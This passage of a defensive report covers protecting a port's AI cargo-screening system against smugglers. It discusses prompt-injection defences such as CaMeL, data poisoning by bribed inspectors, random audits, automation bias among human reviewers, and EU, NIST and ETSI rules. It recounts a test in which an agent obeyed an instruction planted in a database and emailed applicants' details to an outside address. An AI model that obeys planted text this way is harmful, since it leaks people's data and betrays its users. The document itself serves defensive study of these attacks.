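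The port can reduce this risk by having the model fill in a form instead of writing free text. The form might have fields for the type of goods, any chemicals from a fixed list, and whether the shipment fits the importer's usual trade. A form leaves little room to pass an instruction to another model, though a field can still be false. Ordinary software should also search the original declaration for the listed chemicals. If a toy importer's declaration mentions acetone and the form does not, the port knows something went wrong. The search can't detect a chemical that the importer never declared, so the port needs physical evidence for that.

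### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. On a separate set of office tasks, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. The attacks were not very strong, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL.

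Other measurements show a larger drop in completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks switched on, about half as many as the competing design. Both papers promote a rival to CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policy checks, which probably explains some of the gap between their results and these. CaMeL also takes more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without it.

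Much of the lost usefulness comes from having the planning model write its program before it sees any data. It then can't adjust the program when a file has an unexpected layout. This should matter less at the port, where every declaration goes through the same steps. A developer can write that program once, by hand, and leave out the planning model.

A partial copy of CaMeL may give little protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control based on the same idea and found no measurable drop in successful attacks, though the result applies only to that version.

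Protection can also fail when one well-protected agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents to summarise job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague. They had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent took the whole request as an instruction from its user and emailed the details to an outside address. The remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels, which reduced successful attacks in the test to zero. A port that lets its summariser pass free text to a scheduling agent would have the same weakness.

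### Check where data came from

Those agents failed because the text lost its label on the way. Tallam and Miller recommend tagging every value taken from an uploaded file, so that later steps can block irreversible actions based on it.

The port should record who supplied each item, who could have changed it, and when. It can then treat the importer's website as the importer's own claim, however professional the site looks. For training records, it should also record which officer entered the result and whether anyone opened the container. The port can't tell from this information whether an item is true, but it can find everything that came from a person it no longer trusts.

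### Combine sources that one attacker cannot corrupt together

Evtimov and colleagues recommend using several types of input, and models that check one another, to make attacks harder. But adding models that look at the same evidence can help less than expected. Suppose the port runs three X-ray models on each scan and accepts the majority result. Each model misses 5 per cent of ordinary contraband loads and 80 per cent of well-concealed ones.

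| Rule | Ordinary loads missed | Concealed loads missed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 5% | 80% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.7% | 90% |
| Majority of three, identical errors | 5% | 80% |

If the three models' errors are independent, majority voting works very well on ordinary loads but does worse than a single model on concealed ones. Voting improves accuracy only when each model is right more than half the time, and concealment makes each one wrong more than half the time. If the models make identical errors, the vote performs the same as a single model, although the port pays for three.

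Opening a container whenever any of the three models flags it would reduce the share of concealed loads missed from 80 to 51 per cent if the models' errors were independent, but would leave it at 80 per cent if their errors were identical. It would also raise false alarms from 2 per cent of harmless containers to as much as 5.9 per cent, or about 59,000 a year.

The port's three existing inputs are less independent than they look, because the organised group can influence all of them. It packs the container, writes the declaration and can buy a company with a good trading history. Better additions would be the shipping line's record of where the container stopped, the export record held by customs in the country of origin, and a sniffer dog. The group would have to deceive or bribe different people to corrupt each of these.

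A source must also be able to detect the problem. A weighbridge accurate to 50 kilograms would be independent of the X-ray, but it could not reliably detect 40 kilograms of cocaine in a 20-tonne load of tiles.

### When the system gives no answer

A refusal, a crash or a blank summary means nobody has analysed the evidence. The software should record "no result" as a separate outcome and send the case to a person. Otherwise one badly written line of code can record every failure as a clean result. If the port retries with another model and gets a reassuring answer, it should still keep a record of the first failure, because an attacker can write text that stops one model and misleads the next.

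The same applies when sources disagree. Evtimov and colleagues noticed that objects designed to fool a camera often work in some video frames and fail in others, so a label that keeps changing may be a sign of an attack. They also found that when one model passes on an invalid input, the models after it have to process data they weren't built for. Stopping the process early prevents this and gives the attacker less to learn from.

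Attackers can exploit escalation by causing many failures. Suppose 50 declarations a day fail for innocent reasons and an officer spends three minutes on each, or two and a half hours in total. A gang that files 300 unreadable declarations adds 15 hours. The port can shift this burden to the importer by holding the container until the importer files again on a standard form. It can also stop automatic processing for an importer after several failures, as a cash machine keeps a card after three wrong PINs. Evtimov and colleagues support such lockouts, since even their own attacks seldom worked on the first try.

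The port also needs a way to work when the AI is unavailable or managers no longer trust it. A simple list of risk rules, a random draw and officers who can read X-ray images would do. If this fallback were much weaker than the AI, smugglers would have a reason to crash the AI.

Staff can lose the skills that a fallback requires. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels for growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations. During the first three months of routine AI use, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study had no control group, so a change in patients may explain some of the fall. Regular practice without the AI is still a simple precaution.

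### What human reviewers miss

Many deployers rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes, but a person can do that only for the cases the system shows them. In April 2026, Passenger Terminal Today reported that European aviation authorities had certified software from Smiths Detection for "alarm-only" screening of cabin bags, which lets operators review images only of the bags that the software flags. This saves a lot of work, but if a passenger fools the software into clearing a bag, no operator sees the image.

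In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways raise a similar concern about military targeting, where software narrows the options before an officer chooses. They want a named person to be accountable for each engagement and an operator to review every proposed target carefully. These measures would help with false targets, but not with real ones the system left out.

Reviewers who do see a case may rely too heavily on the system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. Sánchez reviews experiments on both kinds in breast screening. In one, 27 radiologists received wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The share of scans they rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced and from 79.7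 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced. In another, ten readers examined cancers that a real system had missed. They detected a median of 71 per cent of the cancers without the AI and 39 per cent with it.

The second result is more worrying for the port, because a smuggler also wants the system to flag nothing. However, both experiments were small and included far more AI errors than would normally occur in a clinic.

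Other research shows people being too sceptical of AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment did not cover errors of omission. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI rather than a person.

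AI assistance can also improve results considerably when nobody is attacking it. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez describes, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent.

The port should therefore keep human review but change how it works. People rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Officers could study each scan for 20 seconds before the score appears, and the software could mix 100 cleared scans with the 100 flagged ones so that officers don't know which is which. Reading all 200 would take a little over an hour a day.

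Checking also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra effort. An officer should therefore see the declaration beside the summary, without having to open another program.

Some outputs are hard to check even then. Pfaff (2026) notes in *Fighting with Data* that a soldier can look at the sensor data to see whether a model has really found a tank, but often has no similar way to check an AI's assessment of what the enemy intends. A reviewer can then judge only whether the assessment sounds plausible, and an attacker can make a false one sound plausible.

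To keep screeners alert, airport software adds stored images of weapons to scans of real bags and records whether the screener notices. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, people find fewer threats when threats are rare, and the added images make threats appear more often and give screeners feedback. The port could do the same with scans of past cocaine loads. The results would measure the officers' attention, but would not reveal a concealment method the port had never seen.

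### Open some cleared containers at random

To find out what the whole system misses, the port has to open containers that it would otherwise release. It clears about 980,000 a year. When no smuggler uses the concealment method, 50 of those contain contraband. When 60 per cent of smugglers use it, 500 do. If officers open 1 per cent of the cleared containers at random, or about 9,800, they find an average of 0.5 missed loads in the first case and 5 in the second. The chance of finding at least one is

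1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39 per cent without the concealment, and
1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99 per cent with it.

A single find is ambiguous, since it is fairly likely even in a normal year. Three or more finds would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is about 1.4 per cent in a normal year and 88 per cent in a year with the concealment. If missed loads arrive evenly, officers can expect the first find about 40 working days into the attack.

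The difficulty is that 9,800 inspections would take up nearly half the inspection bay. Smaller audits are cheaper but less informative.

| Share of cleared containers opened | Inspections a day | Chance of a find, 50 missed | Chance of a find, 500 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 24 | 22% | 92% |
| 1% | 49 | 39% | 99% |

The audit has to be independent of the system it checks. Rescanning the containers with the same model would repeat the same errors, so officers have to unpack them or use a different method, such as dogs. Software that the inspection team can't alter should pick the containers at random shortly before they leave, because a bribed officer could sell a list made the day before. Audits also provide correctly labelled examples for the next round of training.

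### Notice an attack and respond to it

David C advises deployers to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, which may mean the model's full inputs and outputs and every use of a tool. Attackers usually have to refine their methods, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. The port should also log the model version, the score, the threshold and any officer's decision to overrule the system. Without these records, investigators can't work out why a container left. The logs will hold commercial secrets, so the port has to protect them and limit who can read them.

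Several patterns would justify a closer look at the port:

- one importer sends a series of nearly identical loads, each packed slightly differently
- an unusual number of scores fall just below the level that leads to an inspection
- the summariser refuses or fails more often for one shipping agent than for others
- seizures fall sharply while the police report no shortage of cocaine

Each of these signs has innocent explanations. Factories also send identical loads, and seizures may drop because smugglers have moved to another port. Evtimov and colleagues point out that attacks are hard to distinguish from new but genuine changes in the data, so these signs should lead to an investigation rather than a punishment.

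Suppose officers then find cocaine behind frozen fish in a random audit. They should first save the scan, the logs and the exact version of the model. They should then search stored scans for the same arrangement, to learn how many such containers have already left and who imported them. Meanwhile, a temporary rule can send similar loads to inspection.

A temporary rule is useful because replacing a model is slow. Evtimov and colleagues saw cases in which other software depended on the old model's outputs, so engineers had to run the old and new versions side by side, and known weaknesses went unfixed for a long time. They recommend leaving the main model alone and putting separate checks in front of it that engineers can change quickly.

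If the port suddenly searched every fish container, the gang would also learn that its method had been discovered. The port may prefer to present the first few inspections as random while the police identify the people involved, but some cocaine may get through in the meantime. The port should also warn other ports that use the same model, since the method probably works there too. Evtimov and colleagues propose a shared database of such failures.

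### Retrain without learning from the attack

After an attack, investigators should set aside every record connected with the suspects until somebody has checked it, so that the next model isn't trained on false labels. If a suspect inspector handled 500 of a port's 20,000 inspections that year, setting them all aside removes only 2.5 per cent of the examples, so the port can err towards excluding too many records.

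The port should always train its model only on containers that officers have opened, and always require two officers to sign each clean result. Limiting the number of training examples from any one importer would stop a front company from flooding the records with honest shipments, although a gang with a dozen companies could still contribute twelve times the limit.

Before installing a new model, engineers should test it on audited containers that they never use for training, and on every attack the port has faced. They should keep earlier versions of the training data as well as earlier models, because if the false records began two years ago, last year's model was trained on them too.

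### The customs system redesigned

In the redesigned port, the model selects 80 of the 100 containers inspected each day. Another ten are drawn at random from the containers it did not select. The last ten inspections go to new importers, tip-offs and unresolved failures or conflicts. The table matches each measure to an attacker in the port's threat model.

| Measure | Attacker it mainly affects | Cost |
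|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each declaration, with a fixed form, no tools and an ordinary search for listed chemicals | Casual smuggler with copied text | Development time, and less detail in the summary |
| A person handles every missing result or conflict | Casual smuggler, and an organised group that tries to stop the analysis | Several officer hours a day, and delays for some honest importers |
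| Records from shipping lines and foreign customs | Organised group with front companies | Fees, and slow or missing replies |
| Ten random inspections a day by a separate team | Organised group with a reusable method, and the buyers of a supplier's backdoor | Ten fewer places for high-ranked containers |
| Officers read mixed scans before seeing the scores | Organised group and corrupt supplier | About an hour of reading a day |
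| A second X-ray model from another company | Corrupt supplier | A second licence, and more false alarms |
| Two signatures on clean results, and limits on training examples | Organised group with a bribed inspector | A second officer at each inspection |
| One day a month without the AI | Any attacker who can disable the system | Probably fewer seizures on that day |

The random inspections let some cocaine through because they replace inspections the model would have chosen. Suppose the lowest places on the model's list yield contraband in 1.5 per cent of inspections. Giving up ten of those inspections a day would then mean about 30 fewer seizures a year. The concealment method lets through 450 extra loads a year, and the random inspections have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them in that time. If the port could stop the method as soon as it found one, it would prevent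 about 165 of those loads on average. The random inspections would therefore be expected to stop more loads than they miss within the first year if the yearly probability of such an attack is above about 18 per cent. That threshold would be higher if the port responded slowly, and lower if the method would otherwise go unnoticed for several years.

The lorry with forty kilograms of cocaine among its tiles might still leave by the main gate. Its score is still 0.31, it has only a 0.2 per cent chance of being randomly selected for inspection, and its papers may match every other record. The redesign is much more effective against a gang that wants to use the same packing five hundred times, because each load is another chance for the port to discover the method.

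## What do standards and laws ask of deployers?

The customs service could adopt the redesign because it makes sense, but an auditor can insist on it only if a rule requires it. Governments and standards bodies now tell deployers to expect attackers, but nearly all of this advice is voluntary. The main binding rule, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, does not apply until December 2027. It puts the duty on suppliers rather than deployers, and it probably doesn't cover cargo screening.

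### NIST's taxonomy and "SI systems"

NIST first proposed a common vocabulary in a 2019 draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. A new draft replaced it in March 2023, and the final version of that draft came out in January 2024. In the current edition, published in March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues state that the document is voluntary and does not have the force of law. An auditor can therefore use its terms to describe an attack but can't cite it as grounds for demanding a defence.

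The draft successor, Special Publication 2400-102, came out on 9 November 2026, and NIST is taking comments until 18 December. Its main change in substance is a focus on attacks on agentic systems. Its most visible change is the term "SI systems", where SI stands for "super intelligence". This wording follows an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

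The abstract of the draft by Vassilev and colleagues is almost identical to the 2025 one, but uses "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". Superintelligence usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, but it does not have that meaning in the draft. The port's X-ray classifier is therefore an SI system, and a deployer who took the term literally might wrongly ignore the document. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

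### Advice from the security agencies

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is the advice most clearly written for deployers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published it in April 2024 with agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) describes it as best practice for organisations that, like the port, run AI systems somebody else developed. The NSA guidance recommends that deployers require a threat model from the developer and use it to plan their own precautions.

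A second document, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), followed in May 2025 and covers the data that developers and deployers use to train and run AI systems. Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025) lists the NSA document's three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. For the port, examples could be a purchased collection of X-ray images, a bribed inspector's false records, and a tile factory's switch to a new clay. The law firm advises companies to audit existing AI projects as well as new ones.

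Neither document binds the port. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases best practices for AI data security* reports only that the agencies "encouraged" US defence organisations and their contractors to adopt the data guidance, even though these groups have the most reason to expect a capable enemy. An agency can still make the advice binding by writing it into a contract, and a court might use it to judge whether a deployer took reasonable care.

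MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a shared public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS includes case studies and suggested countermeasures, but it is not a set of instructions. The cases include real crimes, such as the fraud against a Chinese tax office, and researchers' demonstrations. A deployer can use the catalogue to check its threat model for gaps, but not to estimate how common attacks are, because the catalogue is incomplete in the same ways as other public records. Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, recommends that security teams use the emerging AI frameworks to identify and assess new risks.

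### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted a more demanding document, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. It sets out 13 principles and refers readers to ATLAS under five of them. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the document builds on earlier guidelines from British and American agencies and on a UK government code of practice.

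The ETSI standard comes closest to requiring deployers to assume there is an attacker. Developers and "system operators", ETSI's term for organisations that deploy or maintain AI systems, "shall" ensure that a system can withstand adversarial attacks. They must also analyse threats and manage the risks. If a developer knows of a threat it cannot resolve, it must tell the operator, who must then tell the people using the system. At the port, if the supplier knew that its X-ray model often misses packages behind frozen fish, it would have to disclose this.

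ETSI's general duty is more helpful than its examples. The threat-modelling provision names data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The last two are privacy attacks, which reveal what was in the training data. A customs service that copied this list into its threat model would leave out smugglers who pack goods to fool the system or plant text to mislead it. The general duty covers the packing, because ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to cause errors with specially crafted inputs. The standard's introduction also mentions indirect prompt injection, the type of attack that uses planted text.

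"Shall" binds only organisations that have agreed to follow the standard or must do so under a contract or law. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but that deadline did not oblige ports to comply. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation. A supplier therefore shouldn't assume that meeting ETSI's requirements proves compliance with the AI Act.

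### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, protection must include measures against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model fail. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers who place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, so an American supplier selling to a European port would have to comply.

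The duty in Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law came into force, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the duty until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and certain kinds of law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

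Systems already in use when the duty begins are exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A public hospital that installs a system in 2027 may therefore have three years longer to comply than the original law allowed, and attackers could target the system during that time.

#### Who has the duty?

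Article 15 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. Deployers have separate duties under Article 26, which the amendment delayed to the same dates. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, report serious incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also make sure that input data are relevant and representative, but only as far as they control those data, and at the port the importers control the declarations.

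This division makes sense for weaknesses that only the provider can repair. It works less well for threat models, which require both the provider's knowledge of the model and the deployer's knowledge of the attackers. A company that sells X-ray software to forty ports may not know that a local gang has bought an importer with a ten-year record of honest trade. Article 26 does not explicitly require the port to study that gang or to test its own system with attacks before using it.

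The customs service could also become a provider, because it combines a bought X-ray model with declarations and trading histories and retrains the model on its own inspections. ETSI notes that an operator that changes a system can count as a provider under the Act. As a provider, the service would have to comply with Article 15 for the combined system if that system were high-risk.

#### Does the Act cover the port?

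A port system that ranks containers probably doesn't count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The high-risk uses listed for law enforcement and border control mostly involve judgements about people, such as whether someone is likely to commit a crime. The Act's introductory text also excludes systems for customs authorities' administrative proceedings from the law-enforcement category. The port's system might become high-risk if it began scoring individual importers as likely offenders.

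Article 15 does not cover several other systems that attackers have strong reasons to deceive. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes software for detecting financial fraud from its entry on creditworthiness. Tools used only for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so most malware scanners are not covered either. The Act does not apply at all to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The 2026 amendment did not change the list of high-risk uses. These exclusions follow from the Act's purpose of protecting people's health, safety and rights from AI. Whether somebody would profit from fooling a system does not affect whether the Act classifies it as high-risk.

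### US defence requirements

For several years, the Pentagon has required realistic testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as intended against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. The requirement is in Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, which binds the Pentagon's own organisations, and they pass the requirement on to suppliers. It is less clear how far the directive applies to software such as Maven, which suggests targets to people but does not fire weapons.

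Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The act gave the Pentagon 180 days to develop a department-wide policy on the security of its AI systems, covering threats such as prompt injection and model tampering. What contractors and commanders must do depends on what that policy contains.

A newer executive order from June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instead gives priority to AI-enabled cyber defence and calls for classified benchmarks for AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). An agency could satisfy both provisions and still use an image classifier that mistakes an inflatable gun for a real one.

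### What could an auditor demand at the port?

Suppose the port's contract with its supplier makes both of them follow the ETSI standard. An auditor could then ask for the following.

| Evidence | Who must supply it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An analysis of threats, updated when a setting changes | Port and supplier | Required |
| Known threats that the supplier cannot resolve | Supplier | Required |
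| Tests carried out before the system goes into use | Port, with the supplier's help | Required |
| Tests by independent specialists | Port and supplier | Recommended |
| A reason for using any poorly documented model | Port | Required |
| Logs of what the system and its users did | Port | Required |
| Evidence that somebody analyses those logs | Port | Recommended |
| A tested plan for handling incidents and recovering | Port and supplier | Required |
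| The ability to restore a version known to be good | Port | Recommended |
| A limit on the share of concealed loads missed | Nobody | Absent |

These requirements are useful. The threat analysis, for example, would at least require someone to record that a gang might bribe an inspector. But the port could supply every required item while its system missed 80 per cent of well-concealed loads. It could also still comply if nobody read its complete logs and it tested the system only against last year's smuggling methods.

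A determined auditor could make a stronger case by citing the duty to withstand attacks and ETSI's recommendation that operators monitor performance for changes that affect security. The auditor could argue that proper monitoring requires random inspections of cleared containers, although the standard does not mention them. The port could reply that the standard lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls.

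Without such a contract, the auditor would have to rely on the customs service's general legal duties and on its own policies. If the system did count as high-risk, the auditor could also ask for the provider's instructions, which must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity the provider tested. For systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, the amended Act lets the office order access and appoint independent experts and auditors.

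Responsibilities after an attack are less settled, at least in the United States. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. The port and its supplier would do better to agree in advance who saves the evidence, who warns other ports, and who pays for a new model.

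### How robust is "appropriate"?

Critics often say these rules require robustness without providing a way to measure it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, and ETSI requires systems to "withstand" attacks without stating how many, or from whom. A supplier could therefore choose the test that makes its product look best, which for Meta SecAlign would be the original evaluation rather than the adaptive one. An auditor couldn't tell from the word "appropriate" which of the two to use. Vague rules also make planning harder for honest suppliers, who can't know in advance whether a regulator will accept their work.

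No single measure yet fits every system. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends heavily on the application. An attack success rate of 1 per cent might be acceptable at the port but not for an email filter, where attempts cost almost nothing. A fixed pass mark could also encourage suppliers to prepare for the attacks in the official test and neglect others.

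In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST argues that the proof supports a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. On that view, a certificate issued two years ago would be weak evidence that a system is secure today.

These are good arguments against one permanent pass mark for all AI systems, but not against measurement. Many countries require cars to pass a roadworthiness test every year because old results go out of date. Regulators could similarly prescribe how to test AI systems and what to report, including the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts and the effect on ordinary work, and leave the acceptable failure rate to each sector. The AI Act leaves room for this, since Article 15 tells the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness, and the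 amended Act provides for guidelines on applying Articles 15 and 26. Until those benchmarks and guidelines exist, a deployer that wants a definite level of protection has to write the acceptable failure rate and the test for it into its own contract.
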